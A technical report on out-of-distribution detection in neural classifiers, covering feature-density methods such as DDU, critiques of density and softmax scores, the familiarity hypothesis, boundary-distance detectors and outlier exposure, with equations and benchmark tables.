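Mukhoti and colleagues combined a density score with softmax entropy in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), a method that needs only one network.

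1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs.
2. Run the training set through the finished network once and record the features.
3. For each class, compute the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of its features and its share $\pi_k$ of the training set.
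4. For a new input with features $h$, compute the density $q(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$.
5. If the density is below a threshold, such as one that 99% of the training data exceeds, flag the input as OOD and disregard the softmax output.
6. Otherwise, use softmax entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous or clear.

Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, DDU gives each class its own covariance. This improved detection in every comparison the researchers made, except those that used house numbers as the OOD data.

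The Gaussians could also supply the class probabilities, which would make the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues keep it because the best fit to the density is generally not the best fit to the labels. In their example, which has three synthetic classes and 4% of the labels wrong, the fitted Gaussians give a completely certain prediction at a point that the label noise makes ambiguous.

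As a check, they trained networks on 1%, 2% and 10% of Dirty-MNIST, their dataset of clear and ambiguous digits. With more training data, the density of test digits rose while softmax entropy stayed about the same. This is the expected pattern, because more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. But density cannot distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones, so the method needs both scores.

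### Feature collapse

A density score fails if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. If the features of an airplane land among those of cats, the density there is high and the detector accepts the airplane. Mukhoti and colleagues call this feature collapse, a term they take from the work that introduced the DUQ method. (Usage varies: in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), it means that a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the features.)

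The proposed remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances, so that inputs far apart stay far apart in feature space:

$$K_L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; K_U\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. The upper bound stops small changes to an input from having huge effects.

Residual connections with spectral normalization can enforce both bounds. A residual layer computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches differences by at most a factor $c$, the triangle inequality gives

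$$(1-c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $c = 0.5$, each layer at most halves a distance. Ten such layers could shrink it by a factor of about 1,000, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network. If $c$ is 1 or more, there is no guarantee. On Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each layer's weights to 3, so spectral normalization can help preserve distances there but can't guarantee it.

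The bounds also concern distances between pixel values, which don't measure what people mean by "unfamiliar". Two photographs of the same dog, one in sunlight and one in shade, may differ more in their pixels than photographs of a dog and a fox on the same lawn.

DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) is one of two earlier methods that pair a distance-preserving network with a special output layer. It has one central point per class in feature space and scores an input by its distance from the nearest one. During training, it penalizes the network when the network's output changes too little or too much with the input. Mukhoti and colleagues object that the features of an ambiguous image lie between two centers, so the image looks far from both, just as an unfamiliar image does. DUQ therefore confuses ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones, as softmax scores do.

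SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) uses spectral normalization and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose uncertainty is larger away from the training data. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the output is a Gaussian distribution over the logits. By default, SNGP uses this distribution's variance to scale the logits down, so unfamiliar inputs get less confident predictions. This brings the softmax output closer to measuring distance from the data, but it still mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity.

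### Results for feature density

Mukhoti and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. The density score without spectral normalization comes from their ablation experiments.

| Score | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
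| Energy | 94.6% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| DUQ | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| Density, no spectral normalization | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| DDU | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Predictive entropy, five networks | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| Mutual information, five networks | 97.2% | 91.3% | 90.9% |

DDU beat softmax entropy by 3.4 points on house numbers and 1.9 on CIFAR-100, and it roughly matched an ensemble with a fraction of the compute. On the two harder OOD datasets, most of the gain came from using density, and spectral normalization added half a point or less.

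Spectral normalization mattered more when CIFAR-100 was the familiar data. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data, density had an AUROC of 78% without spectral normalization, below softmax entropy's 82%. With spectral normalization, density reached 83%, but softmax entropy from the same network also rose to almost 83%. Much of DDU's advantage in that test therefore came from training a better network.

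Residual connections seem to help too. On ImageNet-O, whose images fool a ResNet, DDU reached 71% with a ResNet-50, while softmax entropy was close to chance at 51%. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU reached only 54%. But the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those connections.

These experiments date from the early 2020s, and later results are less uniform. DDU came last in Mucsányi and colleagues' detection test, as noted earlier. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on real tables of data with artificial target values, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty. A version of SNGP was one of the two methods that came closest to it. But they agree with Li and colleagues that accurate epistemic uncertainty need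 not solve OOD detection, so this result is only weak evidence about SNGP as a detector.

### Features the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues extend their "wrong question" thesis to feature scores. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from them with an AUROC of only 54%. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats' features.

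To estimate how common this is in larger networks, they built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. A real detector would not have both to train on. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With the largest vision transformer, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. The features became more useful as model size increased, but only slowly.

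The oracle gives a useful estimate of the overlap, but Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible for any method based on the same features. The oracle is linear, and if OOD features surrounded a familiar cluster evenly on all sides, a distance score could separate them even though no linear classifier could. Where the features are identical, no score computed from them can help, including any logit score. Li and colleagues also tried adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP, which helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

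The severity of the problem depends on which inputs the detector must catch. A network that distinguishes cats from vehicles lacks the features to detect dogs as OOD, but it may well detect static noise. If OOD means any input from any other distribution, some OOD inputs will always have the same features as familiar ones. If the operator wants to catch a particular kind of input, the remedy is to train a network on data that requires it to learn the relevant differences.

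### Irrelevant directions

Even when the features contain the necessary information, it may occupy only a few directions. Li and colleagues selected the directions that best separated each OOD dataset from ImageNet, which again requires access to the OOD images. Using only those directions to compute Mahalanobis distance raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average over four networks.

The other directions do harm by adding noise to the distance. Suppose the familiar features are Gaussian, and OOD features differ only by a shift of five standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance. With $d$ directions, the squared distance of a familiar input has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 8 for 32 directions and 64 for 2,048, the number of features in a ResNet-50. The same shift therefore gives an AUROC of about 95% with 32 directions and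 61% with 2,048.

A designer cannot simply discard the irrelevant directions, because they differ between OOD datasets. For one vision transformer, the directions that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which try to find useful directions from in-distribution data alone, gave little or no improvement with vision transformers. This objection depends entirely on what counts as OOD. A detector meant for every possible shift has to use all the directions and accept the extra noise, but one meant for a known shift can ignore most of them.

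Training the network on examples of what to reject has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, "other", containing cups and skyscrapers. It classified bottles and cans as "other", but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Density and the probability of being OOD

Li and colleagues' last objection applies even to a perfect density model. In their earlier example, with unit-variance Gaussians centered at 0 for familiar data and at 2 for OOD data, the ratio of the two densities is

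$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)} = e^{2x - 2}$$

| Value of x | Density of familiar data | Density ratio | Probability of OOD if both kinds are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 55 | 98% |

A density detector treats −3 and 3 alike, but the first is almost certainly familiar and the second almost certainly OOD.

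The conclusion depends on the OOD distribution. If the OOD data were centered at −2, the two values would swap roles. If they were spread evenly from −10 to 10, the ratio would be a constant divided by $p(x)$ within that range, and thresholding the density would be the best possible rule. Using a density detector amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over whatever space the designer has chosen.

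The objection does not hold if the score is meant to measure outlyingness, because −3 and 3 are equally atypical of the familiar data, wherever the OOD data lie. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier was trained on similar inputs can reasonably want both flagged.

Real density models have further problems. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to ResNet-50 features, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to ImageNet got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. One likely reason is that the inverse of the fitted covariance magnifies directions in which ImageNet features barely vary, and many of these directions may be irrelevant.

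Models of the images themselves also have this difficulty. Across a series of models trained on celebrity faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images eventually got worse as the models fit the faces better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures, because it could often reconstruct the textures accurately from noisy versions without ever having trained on them.

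Typicality measures whether an input has the properties that most samples share, so using it instead of density requires choosing which properties to compare. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, the center has the highest density, but almost all samples lie far from it. The central point is therefore extremely unusual in its distance from the center, but ordinary in the average of its coordinates, which is near zero for almost every sample.

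Li and colleagues also imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is on average a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of every breed would therefore rate a typical dog as far more anomalous than a typical cat. This is useless for detecting other animals, but it could help a breeder looking for rare dogs. Li and colleagues conclude that the user has to define OOD, and that the right features depend on this definition.

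In the road benchmarks surveyed by Shoeb and colleagues, a density score computed from a network's features had an AUPRC of 62% on a benchmark whose cameras and lighting matched the training data, compared with 30% for MSP. On a benchmark that includes snow and night scenes, the density score's AUPRC was below 1%, while MSP's was 16%. The most likely explanation is that the density score responded to the unfamiliar roads as well as to the obstacles on them. The benchmark counts a flag on a snowy road as a false alarm, but that flag would be useful to an operator who wants to know when driving conditions have changed.

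## Why softmax scores still perform well on many benchmarks

In published benchmarks, softmax confidence usually detects OOD inputs with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, whereas one might expect a score that ignores outlyingness to do no better than chance, which is 50%. Pearce and colleagues set out to explain this gap. They also observed that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. In one set of results they collected, for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers, softmax confidence scored 90.6%, an ensemble 93.3% and DUQ 92.7%.

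In the two-Gaussian example, MSP could do well, no better than chance, or far worse, depending on where the OOD points fell, so chance is not quite the right expectation. The question is therefore why unfamiliar images so often land near a decision boundary. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to two tendencies of trained networks that reinforce each other.

### Evenly spread classes

Write $h$ for an image's features and $w_k$ for the last layer's weight vector for class $k$. Leaving out the constant terms, the logit is

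$$w_k^{\top} h = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the two vectors.

Training tends to give the weight vectors similar lengths and to spread them evenly in all directions. Evenly spread vectors of equal length $c$ sum to zero, and expanding the squared length of that sum gives the angle $\theta$ between any two of them:

$$0 = \Big\lVert \sum_k w_k \Big\rVert^2 = Kc^2 + K(K-1)\,c^2\cos\theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

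The angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three and 96° for ten. Pearce and colleagues proved that this arrangement minimizes the training loss with a penalty on large weights, if the classes are equally common and their average features have a fixed length. Each class's features should also cluster tightly along its weight vector, because this puts every cluster as far as possible from the others.

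Real networks come fairly close. In networks ranging from small digit classifiers to an ImageNet model, the constant terms were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the angles between them were near the predicted value. The angles were slightly smaller for related classes, such as dog breeds.

Tight clusters of training images far from every decision boundary enlarge the valid OOD region, the part of feature space where a detector correctly flags an OOD input. Nearly all of the training images then get very high confidence, so an unfamiliar image stands out even if its confidence is only modestly lower.

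Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters by freezing them in several configurations and training the rest of a small network around them. They trained the network on three of the MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST for the OOD images. Every configuration classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only the evenly spread weights and ordinary trainable weights gave a high AUROC. The experiment is small, but it shows that networks with about the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they detect OOD inputs.

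### Networks as filters

Good spacing is not enough, because unfamiliar images could still land inside the clusters or beyond them. The other tendency is for unfamiliar images to produce smaller features. A convolutional filter responds most strongly when part of the image matches the pattern in its weights, and training favors patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these patterns. Any it does contain rarely occur in the usual combination, so its features also point in an unusual direction.

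Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and horse, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at 120° to each other. The table shows what happens when the feature vector gets shorter or turns from the cat vector toward the dog vector.

| Length of features | Angle to cat vector | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0° | 10, −5, −5 | 99.99994% |
| 2 | 0° | 2, −1, −1 | 91% |
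| 10 | 45° | 7.1, 2.6, −9.7 | 98.9% |
| 2 | 45° | 1.4, 0.5, −1.9 | 69% |

If 95% of familiar images have an MSP above 99.9%, a detector that uses 99.9% as its threshold flags every row except the first. Shrinking the features by a factor of five has the same effect as temperature scaling with $T = 5$, except that the features shrink only for some images, which changes the ranking.

Turning the features away from the nearest weight vector reliably lowers confidence only when the weight vectors are well spaced. Pearce and colleagues give a counterexample in which two of three weight vectors point in opposite directions and the third is at right angles to both. In this case, the same turn raises the maximum softmax probability from 66.5% to 70%.

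They summarize both effects in one approximate formula for evenly spread weight vectors of length $c$:

$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\left[-c\,\lVert h \rVert\left(\cos\theta_{\max} + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right]}$$

Here $\cos\theta_{\max}$ is the cosine for the predicted class. The formula assumes that the other cosines stay at $-1/(K-1)$ for every image, so it slightly overstates confidence in unusual images. With ten classes, $c = 1$, features of length 10 and a top cosine of 0.5, the formula gives a confidence of 98.0%. But the ten cosines must sum to zero in this arrangement, so the true confidence cannot exceed 96.6%.

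Much of this is not visible in two-dimensional pictures. Three evenly spread weight vectors lie in a plane, and any part of the feature vector outside that plane adds nothing to the logits. If a 512-dimensional feature vector pointed in a random direction, typically only about 6% of its length would lie in the plane. A vector of length 10 would then act like one of length 0.6, with an MSP of at most 56%. Real features are not random, but in a two-dimensional example they cannot leave the plane at all. Pearce and colleagues add that the network in such an example has nothing to filter.

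They also tested the filter idea by training a network on MNIST digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and giving it about 134 million random images of the same size. The five images that the network most confidently assigned to each digit were noisy, but they all had features reminiscent of real digits. We can infer little from this about photographs of other objects, which have far more structure than noise.

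In another experiment, they trained networks of increasing depth on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other as the OOD dataset. Accuracy soon leveled off, but AUROC kept improving with depth. Deeper filters cover more of the image and so respond to more complete patterns, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain.

The filter can also fail badly. A network trained on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

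### Where the missing points go

The earlier comparison of softmax entropy with feature density averaged results over five training datasets. Pearce and colleagues' results for individual datasets, all with a ResNet-18, vary widely. Feature overlap again means that familiar and unfamiliar images have the same features.

| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
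|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for CIFAR-10's overlap, but its own AUROC and average both require 10.7.)

Extrapolation and ambiguity cause most of the loss on the two grayscale datasets, while overlap causes most of it on the three color datasets. On CIFAR-100, replacing softmax entropy with a density score recovers only 2 of the 19 missing points. The overlap explains why a better-motivated score often gains little on photographs, since it uses the same features as softmax entropy.

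The division is only approximate. An imperfect density model misses some OOD images that a better one would catch, and those errors count as overlap, so the true overlap may be smaller than the table suggests. Pearce and colleagues tried to limit this by tuning the density model for AUROC, but that also gave the model an advantage it would not have against unknown OOD data.

Nearly all of the loss disappeared with pre-trained networks. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained EfficientNet-B1 separately on satellite photographs, tissue slides, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Softmax entropy averaged 99.5%, and density reached 100% after rounding. Pre-training gives the network features for many more kinds of object, so fewer unfamiliar images should share their features with familiar ones.

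But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of pre-training because the datasets changed too, and flowers are easy to tell apart from satellite photographs. Pearce and colleagues also list an earlier result by Hendrycks and colleagues that keeps the datasets fixed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD, pre-training raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 91.8% to 95.7%. This is a useful improvement, but about half of the original gap to 100% remains.

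All of these results come from datasets with little label ambiguity and OOD images from an unrelated dataset, a restriction Pearce and colleagues chose deliberately. They accept that softmax scores do worse when many familiar images are ambiguous. With ordinary MNIST, they measured an AUROC of about 94% for clothing images, ten points above the result for Dirty-MNIST. They see their findings as complementing those of Mukhoti and colleagues, and predict that the average entropy of an ensemble's members still rises on OOD inputs even though individual networks vary.

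### The familiarity hypothesis

The familiarity hypothesis, a broader version of the filter idea, holds that detectors based on logits or softmax scores succeed mainly because unfamiliar objects lack familiar features, and hardly at all because the network detects anything new in them. For example, a network trained to classify cats and dogs can give an airplane small logits because the image lacks ears, fur and whiskers, even if the network has no feature for wings.

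This explains several kinds of error. A dog half hidden behind a sofa shows fewer familiar features, so the detector may flag it even though dogs are a training class. An unfamiliar animal standing beside a fully visible dog may pass, because the dog supplies all the features the network has learned to detect. An unfamiliar object that shares many features with one class should get a confident wrong answer, as happened with the digits and the ankle boots.

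*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this last error the "familiarity trap". New categories that closely resemble training categories tend to get confident predictions. This dependence on resemblance makes near OOD detection hard, and it is also why far OOD detection is often easy.

The hypothesis also fits the weak results for ensembles, whose members may all learn similar features from the same classes. A network with a wider range of features has a better chance of detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

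### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that on small benchmarks, classifiers that were more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at detecting new ones. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 across MSP and two specialized methods. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while rejecting unknown ones, so it deals only with semantic shift.

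They tested this on ImageNet with two sets of 1,000 new classes, an "easy" set far from the training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy and a "hard" set close to them. Across architectures, the correlation was 0.63 for the easy set and 0.88 for the hard one. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pre-training had included some of the classes treated as new.

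They then improved the classifier by training it longer, varying the training images more and softening the labels slightly, but kept the detection score the same. The table shows the AUROC of MSP before and after these changes, alongside the AUROC of the maximum logit and of the best specialized method published earlier. In each case, the network learned some of a dataset's classes and had to reject images of others.

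| Benchmark | MSP, as earlier work reported it | MSP, better training | Maximum logit, better training | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, better training raised MSP's AUROC by 25 points, and MSP overtook the specialized methods. When Vaze and colleagues gave one of those methods the same training improvements, its average AUROC came within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's. Much of the specialized methods' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with poorly trained baselines.

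Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier that minimizes its loss on unlimited data gives accurate probabilities, so they expect stronger classifiers to be better calibrated and to indicate their uncertainty more reliably. But calibration concerns only inputs from the training distribution. A classifier whose 90% confidence is accurate for cats could still assign any confidence to airplanes if it wasn't trained on them.

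Higher accuracy probably explains part of the 25-point gain, because MSP confuses misclassified familiar images with OOD ones, as the report discussed for noisy labels. But it can't explain all of it. Suppose MSP separates correctly classified images from unknown classes with an AUROC of 95%, and misclassified ones with 50%. An overall AUROC of 57.7% would then require an accuracy of only 17%, implausibly low for a trained network with 20 classes. Better training must also have lowered the network's confidence in unknown classes relative to the images it classified correctly, as we would expect from the filter account.

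Higher accuracy is a less reliable sign that a classifier's confidence will be useful for other tasks. In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) compared how well the softmax confidence of 484 ImageNet classifiers separated their right answers from their wrong ones. Across all models, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. Within model families the correlation was often strong, but it was positive for some and negative for others. Vision transformers did best at this task and at detecting classes outside the training set. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs also did better at both. These findings do not contradict those of Vaze and colleagues, because separating right from wrong answers on familiar classes is a different task.

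### Detectors that use boundary distance on purpose

If unfamiliar features tend to lie near decision boundaries, a detector can measure their distance to those boundaries directly. Liu and Qin do this with fDBD (fast Decision Boundary based Detector), whose distance formula and CIFAR-10 results appear earlier in the report. Their ImageNet experiments show how much each part of the score contributes. The table gives averages for a ResNet-50 over four OOD datasets.

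| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 82.0% |
| Energy | 86.2% |
| Average distance to the boundaries | 86.5% |
| Distance from the training mean | 51.8% |
| fDBD: boundary distance divided by distance from the mean | 89.3% |

Distance to the decision boundary detects out-of-distribution inputs well by itself, better than maximum softmax probability and about as well as the energy score. Dividing it by the distance from the training mean adds almost three points, even though the distance from the mean is nearly useless alone.

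A simplified case shows why the division might help. If the training mean is at the origin and the last layer has no constant terms, doubling the features doubles both their distance to every boundary and their distance from the mean. The ratio stays the same, so fDBD depends only on the direction of the features, keeping the cosines in the earlier formula and discarding the norm. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly, but the result suggests that much of the useful signal on ImageNet lies in the unusual direction of OOD features.

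fDBD also averages over all 999 boundaries between the predicted class and the others. Detection improved steadily as Liu and Qin included more of them, which a single nearest distance would miss. An image of a dog that the network finds hard to distinguish from another breed is close to one boundary but far from most of the others, whereas features with no clear resemblance to any class may be fairly close to many.

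To support the method, Liu and Qin use the same even arrangement of classes as Pearce and colleagues. They prove that among features at a given distance from the mean, within a certain range, those in the familiar clusters lie farther from the nearest boundary on average. But they assume that OOD features fall outside the clusters, which rules out feature overlap. Where overlap is the main problem, measuring boundary distance more carefully cannot solve it.

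### MSP on current benchmarks

MSP still detects far OOD images moderately well, but many other scores now beat it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares standard detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the table shows the averages.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
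| MSP | 85.2% | 51.5% |
| MSP with temperature scaling | 87.6% | 46.6% |
| Energy | 89.5% | 38.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 86.4% | 40.9% |

MSP accepts about half of the far OOD images. The energy score, which also needs no extra training, accepts 13 percentage points fewer. But MSP beats plain Mahalanobis distance by 11 points of AUROC, even though Mahalanobis distance is designed to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Textures are the exception, where Mahalanobis distance scores 90% and MSP scores 82%.

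In the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, the single ImageNet network had an AUROC of about 78% on near OOD images. One of the two near OOD datasets was SSB-hard, which comes from the hard ImageNet classes of Vaze and colleagues. The network's AUROC was hardly higher on far OOD images, where it was seven points below the MSP result in the table above. The two benchmarks used different networks and slightly different OOD images, so a single figure for "softmax on ImageNet" can be misleading.

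MSP usually detects far OOD images better than near ones, but this order does not hold when the network is trained on CIFAR-100. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) lists AUROCs for MSP of 78.5% and 82.1% on two near OOD datasets, and between 76% and 79% on the far ones. Far OOD images look very different from the training images to a person, but a network trained on small photographs may not give them unusual features.

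Wang and Xiao also tested whether moving each image's features toward the training classes before scoring improves detection. The best version of their rule raised AUROC on the data they used to select it but lowered AUROC on the target benchmarks. Moving features toward a class can make both familiar and unfamiliar images look more familiar, so AUROC improves only if the change corrects the ranking of more familiar-unfamiliar pairs than it reverses.

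Some of the reported gains over simple scores also depend on which OOD data researchers used to fit the detector. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared a distance score that uses no OOD data with detectors fitted in two ways. They trained the detectors either on half of the OOD dataset used for testing, with the other half held out for the test, or only on different OOD datasets.

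| Detector | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, unseen OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, unseen OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score, no OOD data | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear detector fitted to the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the linear detector's gain disappeared when the OOD dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse than the distance score that used no OOD data. It had apparently learned to recognize particular datasets, such as images of house numbers, more than unfamiliar inputs in general.

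Choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset caused no such inflation, so the problem does not affect every tuned detector. MSP has nothing to fit, so its reported results look less impressive, but none of its AUROC comes from prior access to the OOD data.

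## When label ambiguity does mark an unfamiliar input

Wang and Aitchison argue that aleatoric uncertainty marks images that have no valid label. They dispute the conventional argument that it reflects competition between known classes and is therefore the wrong signal for inputs that belong to none of them. In their thought experiment, people see a photograph of a radio and must label it "cat" or "dog". Seeing more cats, dogs or radios would not help, because the question has no right answer. They can only choose at random, and that randomness is aleatoric.

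The argument applies only to semantic shift, since people would still agree on the label of a cartoon dog. Wang and Aitchison point out that it also describes a different situation from the usual reject option. A hospital that refers a difficult scan to a specialist expects the specialist to know the answer, but a specialist couldn't correctly label a radio if the only choices were cat and dog.

### A model of dataset curation

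Wang and Aitchison formalize the idea with a model that Aitchison had developed earlier to describe how researchers build image datasets. $S$ annotators label each image independently, and each chooses class $y$ with probability $p_y$. If they all agree, the image enters the dataset with that label. If anyone disagrees, the curators discard the image as having no valid label. The probabilities of the two outcomes are

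$$P(\text{label } y) = p_y^S, \qquad P(\text{no valid label}) = 1 - \sum_y p_y^S$$

The second probability is zero when every annotator is certain to choose the same class, and highest when all classes are equally likely. The table gives its values for two classes. Wang and Aitchison use $S = 10$.

| One annotator's probabilities (cat / dog) | No valid label, S = 3 | No valid label, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
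| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Some well-known datasets were built roughly this way. CIFAR-10's annotators were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and the ImageNet team required several online workers to agree on an image's class.

The model also assumes that annotators disagree only about OOD images. A dark smudge that could be a cat or a dog therefore counts as OOD, even if the camera will often produce such smudges in use, so the model leaves no room for inputs that are familiar but ambiguous. Annotators can also agree on the label for an OOD image. Ten people who have to call a fox a cat or a dog might all say "dog", and the fox would enter the dataset as a dog.

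With two classes, the probability of having no valid label falls as MSP rises, so the two scores rank inputs identically. The formula therefore gives a reason to use softmax uncertainty but doesn't produce a better detector. It also describes how people would label a radio, whereas a detector relies on the network's predictions. Curation has removed radios from the training set, so the network has no examples of the disagreement it is supposed to predict.

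The formula's practical use is in training, because a Bayesian method needs a probability for every training example and the usual ways of training on outliers do not supply one. The curation model does, so an outlier can count as an observation of "no valid label". Because the number of outliers in the training set is arbitrary, Wang and Aitchison also let the network learn a constant that scales the odds of that outcome.

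### The same model with and without outliers

They first tried the model on two interlocking crescents of points, with 2,000 points in each class. A small network trained on the crescents alone made confident predictions almost everywhere and gave "no valid label" a high probability only in a small region around the decision boundary, as the objection to softmax scores predicts. When they added 2,000 artificial outliers to the training set, the network treated the area around the crescents as having valid labels and the area farther away as OOD. The curation model was the same in both cases, so the outliers caused the change.

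For images, Wang and Aitchison trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and took the outliers from a low-resolution version of ImageNet. Using predictive entropy as the score, they compared an ordinary Bayesian neural network, a single network trained with outlier exposure, and their own combination of Bayesian sampling and outliers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six runs.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Bayesian, no outliers | Single network with outliers | Bayesian with outliers |
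|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.4% | 88.2% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.4% | 93.3% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 76.0% | 75.2% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.0% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

Adding outliers to the Bayesian network raised its AUROC by 6 to 9 points. The comparison with the single network is harder to interpret, because both the loss and the number of sampled networks differ. That baseline also looks weak, since other researchers report average AUROCs of about 98% for single CIFAR-10 networks trained with outliers, as described below. The experiment therefore supports training on outliers more clearly than adding Bayesian sampling.

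### What outlier exposure teaches a network

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the method in its general form. For classifiers, they fine-tuned a trained network with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log q(k \mid x')\right]$$

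where $q$ is the network's softmax output. The second term is lowest when the network gives every class a probability of $1/K$ on the outliers. The outliers used in training came from different datasets than the OOD inputs used in testing.

| Familiar data | AUROC of MSP | After outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
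| Movie reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

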